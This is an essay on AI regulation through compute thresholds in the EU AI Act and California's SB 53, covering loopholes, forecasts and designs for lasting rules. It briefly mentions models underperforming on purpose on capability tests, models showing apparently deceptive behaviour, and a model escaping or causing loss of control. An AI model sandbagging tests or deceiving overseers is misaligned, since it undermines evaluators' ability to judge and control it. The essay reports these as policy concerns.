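These estimates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their plausible range for the sixfold figure runs from no improvement to 50-fold. The gains may also depend on a model's size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, with a possible gain of only 20-fold for very small models. It attributes 72% of the gains it measured at 2023 compute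 levels (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the switch to the transformer design that most language models now use. Progress that comes in jumps like this would be hard to match with a fixed schedule of reductions.

EU negotiators settled the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 3.7 × 10^23 now. If it has fallen sixfold each year, the same capability would take less than 10^23, the level at which even the Act's basic duties begin. This may have done little harm so far, because models that capable have been on sale for years without causing a catastrophe.

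The same arithmetic is more worrying when applied to today's models. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, another developer could reproduce that ability in late 2029 with less than half a percent of the compute Astra required.

### Ways to stay under the number

Developers can also reach a capability with less training compute by building on existing models or by using more compute after training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute several of these techniques save.

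In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators should assume this and similar forms of reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. A distilled model trained with 10^25 operations might then match one trained from scratch with 10^26.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines deal with part of this problem. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer who distils a model trained with more than 10^23 operations must add the compute used to train the original to its own total. But a developer who distils a rival's closed model from its answers will often not know that figure. The total can also stay below 10^25 if the original was itself an efficient model.

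Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and training it further instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76%, enough to bring many models from just above a threshold to just below it.

Pistillo and Villalobos found that once fine-tuning used 14.4% as much compute as the original training, it made a statistically significant difference of about 2% to a model's general performance. They recommend counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original. Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect on a narrow skill such as mathematics.

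A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not reach any threshold. The Commission's draft guidelines would have presumed that such a company had the strictest duties only if its own changes used more than a third of 10^25 operations. The AI Office assumed no existing modification was that large, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Under that test, several companies could improve a model in turn without any of them passing the limit.

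Compute thresholds are least suited to capability gains from computation at the time of use, called inference. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. In mathematics and coding, even more inference could replace 99.9% or more. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the thresholds in the AI Act, President Biden's order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none attached a duty to inference.

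Suppose an answer normally costs one cent. With 100 to 1,000 times more inference, it costs $1 to $10. A company with millions of customers could hardly afford that for every question, but a criminal who needs one working attack on a bank could. Extra inference is therefore a poor way to run a popular product under the threshold, but it works fairly well for misusing an existing model under the threshold.

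Developers have good commercial reasons to use all these techniques, since they save money or improve the product. A fixed number would therefore lose coverage even if nobody was trying to avoid the law.

### Why the number also catches more models

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the American one.

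Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed the total computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that developers would divide it between large and small models roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection for the 10^26 threshold, counting only notable models, such as those with record test scores or very wide use.

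| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated count, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI projection, start of 2027 | | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI projection, 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

These figures don't translate directly into the number of models under the AI Act. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never be sold in Europe, and that others, such as video generators, may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

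The forecasts are also hard to check. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22, but it had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33. There seems to be no reliable public count for late 2026, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months.

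The 33 models came from 12 developers, including the oil company Saudi Aramco. Each newcomer to the list has a reason to want the threshold raised. Small developers probably have more reason than OpenAI or Google, which can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers. Large developers might prefer a low threshold that also covers their new competitors, much as the big refiners wanted small refineries to follow the lead rules.

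Regulators may also welcome a higher threshold. The AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety in 2026, roughly one for each model on Epoch AI's list. With 165 models and the same staff, there would be more than four models per person. Pressure to raise the threshold therefore comes from the rule's supporters as well as its opponents, while few organised groups would gain from lowering it.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the industry, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models each year. But if the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall outside the threshold after about 17 months, although it would be no less dangerous.

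### Who can change the number

Article 51, in the European Commission's text, lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for the Commission to amend the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the Act contains no formula for updates and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

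The Commission has discussed an update for more than a year. It planned to brief governments in September 2025 on changing the threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. An internal note from February 2026 listed a threshold review among the year's priorities (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). Yet in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July, after the omnibus had amended other parts of the Act, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

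The Commission moved faster on the lower tier. Its draft guidelines in 2025 set the threshold for the basic duties at 10^22 operations. The final version raised it tenfold to 10^23 that July, before the duties applied and without a vote in Parliament. In *EU Commission* (2025), Orrick expected the guidelines to change again as the technology develops.

The Commission can also place an individual model in the upper tier even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can consider the model's abilities and reach, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use it. This lets the EU deal with an efficient but dangerous model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

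California's SB 53 has a slower procedure for updating its threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature, which would then have to pass a bill. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the compute threshold is still 10^26 operations.

Earlier Californian proposals were more flexible. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the threshold from 2027. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a draft of the bill that covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That definition would have adjusted automatically as algorithms improved, but developers would have had to predict test results instead of counting operations.

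SB 53's main duties also require a developer to have more than $500 million in revenue. Better algorithms do not make this floor outdated, and it exempts small newcomers whose models pass 10^26 operations, which keeps them from joining the law's opponents. But because the main duties apply only to companies that meet both tests, a developer with $400 million in revenue avoids them however large its model is, and so does a much richer one whose models all stay just below 10^26.

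A few months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues advised against general tests of company size. They warned that such tests could miss small companies with very influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Combining a revenue test with a compute test excludes those large firms but can still miss the small companies.

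### An easy update is also an easy way out

A compute threshold that nobody can change will eventually cover the wrong models, but letting one body change it easily also makes it easy to abuse. Uuk (2026) defends the flexible approach in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, arguing that lawmakers deliberately left details to a code of practice so that the rules could develop with the technology. In October, the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, also defended the AI Act's ability to keep up, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

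Even a well-meant update to a threshold can have a large effect. Epoch AI gave a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and 23 of those were below 10^26. Raising the European threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025 would have removed those 23. That might have been reasonable if the aim was to focus on frontier models, but it would have been a serious loss if some of the 23 were dangerous.

If the Commission wanted the rule to cover no known model, it could go further and set the threshold at 10^28 FLOP, 20 times the compute of the largest known training run. Developers would take nearly two years to reach that level if the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The Commission could still present the change as a technical update.

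Parliament or the Council could block the update, normally within three months, but Parliament would need a majority of all its members and the Council would need a qualified majority of governments. If neither reached its majority, the new number would take effect. Deadlock would therefore help whoever wanted to change the rule, even though it helps to keep a fixed application date in place.

Under California's procedure, the threshold stays at 10^26 if there is deadlock, whether the department wants to raise it to please the industry or lower it because a smaller model has proved dangerous.

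If the Commission raised the threshold too far, developers' growing use of compute would eventually bring their largest models back above it, unless the Commission kept raising it. That growth would not solve the problem created by better algorithms, because a model trained with less compute than the threshold stays below it. California's fixed number therefore protects fairly well against a government that wants to exempt the largest developers, but much less well against a dangerous ability that comes to require little compute.

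### Is compute still worth measuring?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her case, training compute has no stable relationship with risk, and the thresholds do not account for improvements developers make after training.

Later developments support part of this. In late 2024, companies began releasing "reasoning" models, which use much more inference compute. Ho and colleagues found that all the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, and that leading models had been improving almost twice as fast since about April 2024. But they also found that capability still rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Training compute has become a less complete measure of what a model can do, though it is still informative.

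Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that lawmakers will keep mistiming AI rules because they cannot tell which technical approach will last. The AI Act's drafters first wrote rules for particular uses of AI, then added a compute threshold when general-purpose models became important, just before the industry turned to inference.

Leicht also doubts the usual alternative, a rule that starts when models reach a stated capability. Companies cannot predict what an expert panel will decide, and if the rule relies on a test instead, developers can train for it or have the model underperform on purpose. He also expects politicians to avoid such rules because they get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years. He does support transparency duties, which depend less on the technology. California's main duties are largely of this kind, so covering a harmless model by mistake puts a relatively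 small burden on its developer.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on the grounds that compute need only pick out models for closer inspection, and Bommasani and colleagues likewise advised against using it alone. This defence works well when a threshold covers too many models, because inspection can clear the harmless ones, but less well when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, since nobody inspects it. The Commission's power to designate individual models partly fills that gap, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

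The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 slightly strengthen the case for compute thresholds. Both companies had several models on Epoch AI's list, so a compute filter would have directed regulators to both. This was an easy test, however, because anyone who followed AI could have named those companies without counting operations. The federal government has moved to classified tests of hacking ability for its voluntary reviews, while the EU and the states still use compute.

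All these filters depend on honest reporting. Ansari found that none of the jurisdictions he examined had an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figures.

For the next few years, the first model with a new dangerous ability will probably still come from one of the largest training runs, so a compute threshold can give a regulator early notice of it. The threshold will be much less useful against later models that need less compute to reach the same ability, and these may come from developers the regulator has never heard of.

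## Which design features make an AI threshold more likely to last

Lawmakers who have chosen a compute threshold still have to decide how the rule starts, who pays for it and who can change it. These choices affect how long the rule lasts, but none guarantees that it will last. In the fourteen cases compared earlier, no single feature separated the limits governments kept from those they dropped, so the judgements below rest on theory and a few examples.

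### How the rule starts

A fixed date is usually safer than a condition. Somebody has to decide whether a condition has been met, and opponents can lobby that person or prevent it from being met. EU lawmakers removed the readiness condition from the Commission's plan for the high-risk rules and kept only fixed dates. But a fixed date can arrive before anyone is ready. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, instead recommend a "sunrise clause" that delays a law until the agency has the expertise to enforce it. That would avoid pointless paperwork, but it would also let opponents block the law by denying the agency funding.

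Finishing the standards and setting up the enforcer before a threshold applies removes the best excuse for delaying it. When enforcement of the AI Act's model rules began, they had a code of practice and a single office to enforce them, while the high-risk rules still lacked standards. Preparing this early costs public money, and some of it is wasted if the rule changes before it applies.

Raising a requirement gradually spreads the cost and gives some companies a reason to invest early. Most of the limits that governments kept rose in steps, but so did most of those they abandoned. *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan for slowing AI development from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would make developers devote about 5% of their computing power to safety research at first and 25% once the scheme worked. The AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, take effect all at once for each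 type of system. One drawback of steps is that each gives opponents another date to attack.

A rule is also more likely to last if it takes effect and stays up to date without anyone having to act. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) is about laws that update without further action by Congress, such as proposed tax cuts that would have shrunk automatically if economic growth disappointed. The automatic American light-bulb ban eventually took effect, but only after a dispute over whether its conditions had been met. California's SB 53 has a weak default because its compute threshold stays the same unless the legislature passes a bill. Automatic updates can also go wrong, and stopping one may then require a new law.

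### Who pays and who gains

A few rich companies can easily organise against a rule, but a rule that burdens many people or companies has opponents in every electoral district. Such a rule can still last, as the higher American pension age has. State laws that cover only a handful of frontier developers have lasted better than Colorado's broader law, but they also required less. A narrow rule can also miss a dangerous model from a small developer.

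The support of companies that gain early may matter more. Large refiners helped to save the American limits on lead in petrol because they had already paid to comply. Most AI rules give no similar stake to a developer that passes a safety test before its rivals. A government could offer such developers faster approvals or preference in public contracts. They would then have a reason to defend the rule, but they might defend it long after it had stopped being useful, or use it to keep out newcomers.

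Disclosure rules tend to last longer than rules that require companies to stop an activity, because companies have less reason to fight disclosure. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned some releases, but signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. But disclosure rules offer weaker protection. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

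Anthropic's draft federal bill combines broad disclosure requirements with a narrow power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Such a power might last because developers would rarely expect to face it.

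### Who can change the rule

A threshold is more likely to last in a statute than in an executive order, like the one that set President Biden's reporting threshold, because more people must agree to repeal a statute. But a statute can still go unenforced, as the American ban on TikTok did.

A rule is somewhat more likely to last if several parties can enforce it. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, recommend drawing on federal, state and private enforcers. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. State rules would then remain if the federal government lost interest, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

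Delegating decisions to an independent body takes them away from politicians who face elections, but it doesn't always make them firmer. California's air regulator weakened its own electric car quotas in 1996. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be based on FINRA, an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers.

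Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, worry that a regulator funded by industry would go easy on it. They want money from neutral sources to pay for writing the standards, and multi-year agreements that tie companies' funding to access to their models, so that companies cannot quietly withdraw either one. Independence also makes a regulator less accountable to voters, who find it harder to remove one they dislike.

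Expiry clauses make a rule end unless lawmakers renew it. Dickinson and Frazier favour them because a rule's supporters must then show that it works. Kysar (2011) argues that these clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Rules with organised beneficiaries are also more likely to be renewed. Companies helped make the temporary ban on taxing internet access permanent, but the people an AI safety rule protects have no comparable lobby.

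An expiry clause could instead apply to the company's permission to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which AI companies would need a federal charter and have to get it reapproved every ten years. Congress itself would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. If Congress deadlocked, such a company could lose its charter while the rule stayed in force. But investors would face great uncertainty, and Congress could use a renewal to punish a company for its politics.

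Agreement among rival states weakens the most common argument for abandoning a limit, which is that competitors will carry on regardless. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders helped keep its members in the treaty. The United States and China have no such agreement on training AI models. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* argues that powerful states that signed a conditional treaty would have an interest in checking one another's compliance. That interest would not by itself enable them to find a hidden data centre. The AI Futures Project warns that a long agreement could leave large amounts of computing power unused for AI development, which would make progress dangerously fast if the agreement collapsed.

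### Two drafts of a compute cap

Suppose the US government decides in 2027 to cap training runs at 10^28 operations from 2029. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that level during 2028, so the cap would restrict them as soon as it began. Both drafts below are invented.

| | Fragile draft | Sturdier draft | What the change buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive order | Act of Congress | A new president cannot end the cap alone |
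| Start | 1 July 2029, if safety tests are ready | 1 January 2029 | Nobody can stop the cap by delaying the tests |
| Earlier steps | None | Safety reports above 10^27 from January 2028 | Developers and officials get a year's practice |
| Safety tests | An agency will write them | The law contains a basic test until the agency replaces it | Missing standards no longer justify a delay |
| Larger runs | Banned | Allowed after an independent assessment | Developers of safe models have less reason to seek repeal |
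| Changing the number | The agency, at any time | Raising it takes published evidence and a year's wait | Opponents of a weaker cap have time to respond |
| Models trained earlier | Exempt for good | Exempt for two years | Developers gain less by rushing |
| Money | Yearly budget | Five-year levy on the developers | Congress cannot starve the agency by doing nothing |
| Enforcement | Justice Department | State attorneys general as well | Federal inaction does not end enforcement |

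The next president takes office on 20 January 2029 and, under the fragile draft, would have more than five months to revoke the order before the cap applied to anyone. The cap in the sturdier draft would already be in force, and removing it would take a new act of Congress.

Several of these changes could backfire. The basic test might be badly out of date by 2029. The year's wait could hold up models that scientists had already shown to be safe. An agency funded by a levy may become too friendly with the companies paying it.

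The sturdier draft is also much harder to pass. Suppose a president has a 60% chance of issuing the order, and the order, once issued, has a 40% chance of lasting until the cap applies. The cap then has a 24% chance of taking effect. If Congress has a 25% chance of passing the law, and the law, once passed, has an 80% chance of lasting that long, the cap has a 20% chance. On these numbers, a supporter who cared only about the cap taking effect should choose the order. A president could also issue the order first and ask Congress for the law afterwards.

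### If-then commitments

The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are if-then commitments, a kind of rule that regulators could also enforce. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. His example commitment applies to any model whose advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

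The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Because no test is perfect, Karnofsky suggests starting these safeguards when a model comes close to the capability.

A promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a set limit appeals to people who disagree about AI. Those who expect dangerous models soon also expect safeguards soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little more than testing. But when a model approaches the limit, the sceptics learn that they will have to pay for the safeguards too, and they may withdraw their support just when it matters.

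Most existing commitments of this kind are voluntary, so a company's leaders can undo them if they accept some bad publicity. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He thought regulators might be able to turn well-tested commitments into law in as little as two years, but more than two years later, large developers still choose their own limits.

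He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that would apply if a developer outside the scheme was about to build a more capable model. Such a clause makes a commitment easier to sign, and all three leading companies now have some form of it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause because models have already met, or nearly met, conditions that a cautious person might have set in 2020, such as showing apparently deceptive behaviour. This test is unfair to the companies, because its author chose the conditions knowing what models would later do. But a developer can just as easily use hindsight to explain why an old condition no longer matters, which is a reason to write the condition down precisely and have someone else judge it.

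### Adaptive laws

Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislatures pass many conditional rules now, each taking effect only if its condition is met. If AI destroyed jobs, unemployment benefits would rise automatically. If models reached a set level of ability, developers could no longer train them on research about human psychological weaknesses. Some rules would become gradually stricter as models became more powerful.

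Companies would know in advance which rules each development would bring, and politicians could act without first agreeing on a forecast. Skladany counts it as an advantage that legislators could always change these laws, but this means an ordinary majority could repeal a conditional rule before it applied, and hardly anyone would notice. The triggers would also cause disputes, because economists would probably disagree about how many job losses were due to AI. A government that disliked the resulting bill could pick the lowest estimate.

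Gould and Van Loo, whose main case study is financial crises, would combine automatic triggers with legal minimums that agencies may raise but not lower. This prevents a captured agency from quietly weakening a rule, though Congress could still do so. Lowering a compute threshold makes the rule stricter, so the drafter would have to let the agency lower the number but not raise it. Correcting a number that was too low would then require a new law.

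### Building the state's capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should postpone most limits on AI and prepare to impose good ones. They see a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows which rules that would require, but skilled regulators take years to recruit and train. They therefore want governments to spend almost without limit on collecting information, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and hiring experts, and to avoid rules that slow innovation.

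The programme should attract little opposition from companies, since taxpayers bear most of the cost. But one of Winter and Bullock's examples shows that a light burden is not enough to make a rule last. They estimate that the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, yet the rule never took effect because a new president revoked the order behind it.

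Institutions may be harder to destroy than rules, because a new government can use them for its own purposes. The US AI Safety Institute, founded under President Biden, survived the change of president as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give it a permanent legal basis and more money. A hostile president could still leave its posts empty, and Congress could cut its budget. The center could also decline without anyone deciding to weaken it, since AI companies can offer its best staff many times their government salary.

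Winter and Bullock would usually let an agency define which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have responded to this faster than a legislature. Winter and Bullock rely partly on White House oversight to stop the agency from abusing this power, but that oversight would not help if the White House wanted to exempt the largest developers.

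### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier rules to companies instead of models. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. The rules would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects its technical secrets and vets its staff, which a law about individual models could easily miss.

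They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A company that spends $300 million a year and increases this by 30% annually would take about four and a half years to reach a $1 billion threshold. A developer whose training runs use 30% of a compute threshold, and grow fivefold a year, would cross it in about nine months. A spending threshold therefore gains new opponents more slowly, and politicians have fewer occasions to reopen it.

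Covering companies based on their spending also reduces their incentive to avoid testing for dangerous abilities, because a company that is already covered gains less from not knowing what its models can do.

A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Dangerous capabilities may also spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

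If the threshold were in a federal statute, only Congress could change it. Repeal would give a handful of companies a large and visible benefit, which might embarrass politicians, but those companies would be rich enough to lobby for years. At least one large developer accepts the principle, since Anthropic's policy framework uses a similar test that covers companies with very large models and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

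### Pacing frontier development

The AI Futures Project wants to control how quickly the most capable models improve, mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The first of its four options is a temporary pause on improvements, which would be quick to impose, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

Under the next option, companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their computing power for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. Publication would discourage cheating because rivals could copy any improvement that a company disguised as safety work.

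An alternative would let developers automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option sets a maximum level of risk, and independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate each company's risk.

Percentage limits don't go out of date the way a fixed number of operations does, but they allow more computing as the industry grows. If a company's computing power grew fourfold a year, 5% of it in two years would equal 80% of the company's total today. The Project would have the government adjust the percentages as it measured progress, so the limit would depend on officials continuing to tighten it.

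The risk limit is closer to what the Project cares about but much easier to manipulate. The Project's example allows each company a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each month. Three such companies would together have about a 42% chance of causing one within 18 months. The Project calls this level enormously high but thinks even this might be hard to achieve. It also warns that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

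The US government could undo any of these options quickly and easily if they rested on executive power. A developer could return its chips to training within days, whereas a farmer who has replaced his cages can't easily go back. The Project expects the government to speed up again if China is about to overtake the United States, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It accepts that domestic pacing can last only for a limited time, and would prefer an international agreement.

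The legal basis is also doubtful. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose pacing with little preparation. A reader commenting on its post replied that no existing statute mentions limits on training, and that a new law with working regulations would take four to six years. Governments sometimes act without clear legal authority. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. But a practice that depends on one president's wishes can end when those wishes change.

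Another reader pointed out that auditors' access to AI companies is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it once an audit threatened to slow its work. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and giving AI auditors the same right would probably do more to make the plan last than choosing the best percentage.

### The case for waiting

All this assumes the rule is worth keeping. Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting too early than too late, because a bad law is hard to remove. Companies reorganise around it, and the people who sell compliance services want to keep it. Dickinson and Frazier cite California's flammability rule for furniture, which became a national standard in practice and put potentially toxic chemicals in people's homes. Some of the design features above, such as creating groups that benefit early, would make a mistake like this last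 longer.

Rinehart (2025) makes a related argument from finance in *The Value of Waiting*. A company that can invest later has a "real option", a right to act without an obligation to do so. A government that has not yet regulated AI has a similar option. It can learn more before choosing a rule, and that flexibility has value even if a rule adopted today looks beneficial.

Waiting can be better than adopting a cap that nobody can ever repeal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose large models are equally likely to prove dangerous or safe. Adopting the cap now brings a benefit of 20 if they are dangerous and a loss of 10 if they are safe, so it is worth 5 on average. A government that waits a year and imposes the cap only if the models prove dangerous gets a benefit of 16 instead of 20, because some harm occurs in the meantime. It has a 50% chance of needing the cap, so waiting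 is worth 8 on average.

But this assumes the government will act once it knows the danger. If it has only a 50% chance of getting a law through, waiting is worth 4, and even the permanent cap is better. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023, so some doubt is reasonable. Waiting is also worth much less if the harm in the first year could be catastrophic.

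The ability to repeal a rule also changes the comparison between adopting it now and waiting. If the government can remove an unnecessary cap after a year, at a loss of only 2, adopting the cap now is worth 9, which is better than waiting. Adopting now remains better only if the chance of repeal in the safe case is above 75%. Making the rule harder to repeal lowers that chance. It helps protect a good rule from a government that wants to abandon it, but it also makes a bad rule harder to remove when a government needs to.

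The most commonly proposed feature is a review clause, which requires lawmakers to look at the evidence on a set date. Dickinson and Frazier suggest that the law name who does the review, what they measure and which findings lead to repeal. They doubt that many legislatures would do this properly, because revising a law can look like backtracking and voters reward visible action. A review can also give lobbyists a scheduled opportunity to press for changes, as it did with the EU's 2035 limit on car emissions.

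Lawmakers can also choose duties that are easy to reverse. A developer can stop filing reports or restart a postponed training run, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. This difference favours some early caution. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who go a year without a medical tool they need. Duties that are easy to reverse are also easy to drop for bad reasons.

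Limiting who may revise the rule is meant to allow corrections without making the rule easy to abandon. An agency could change the compute threshold if independent scientists published evidence supporting the change, while only the legislature could remove the duty itself. Much of that evidence would still come from the companies the rule covers, and scientists may disagree about what it means. The legislature could also repeal the whole law without any evidence if it had the votes.
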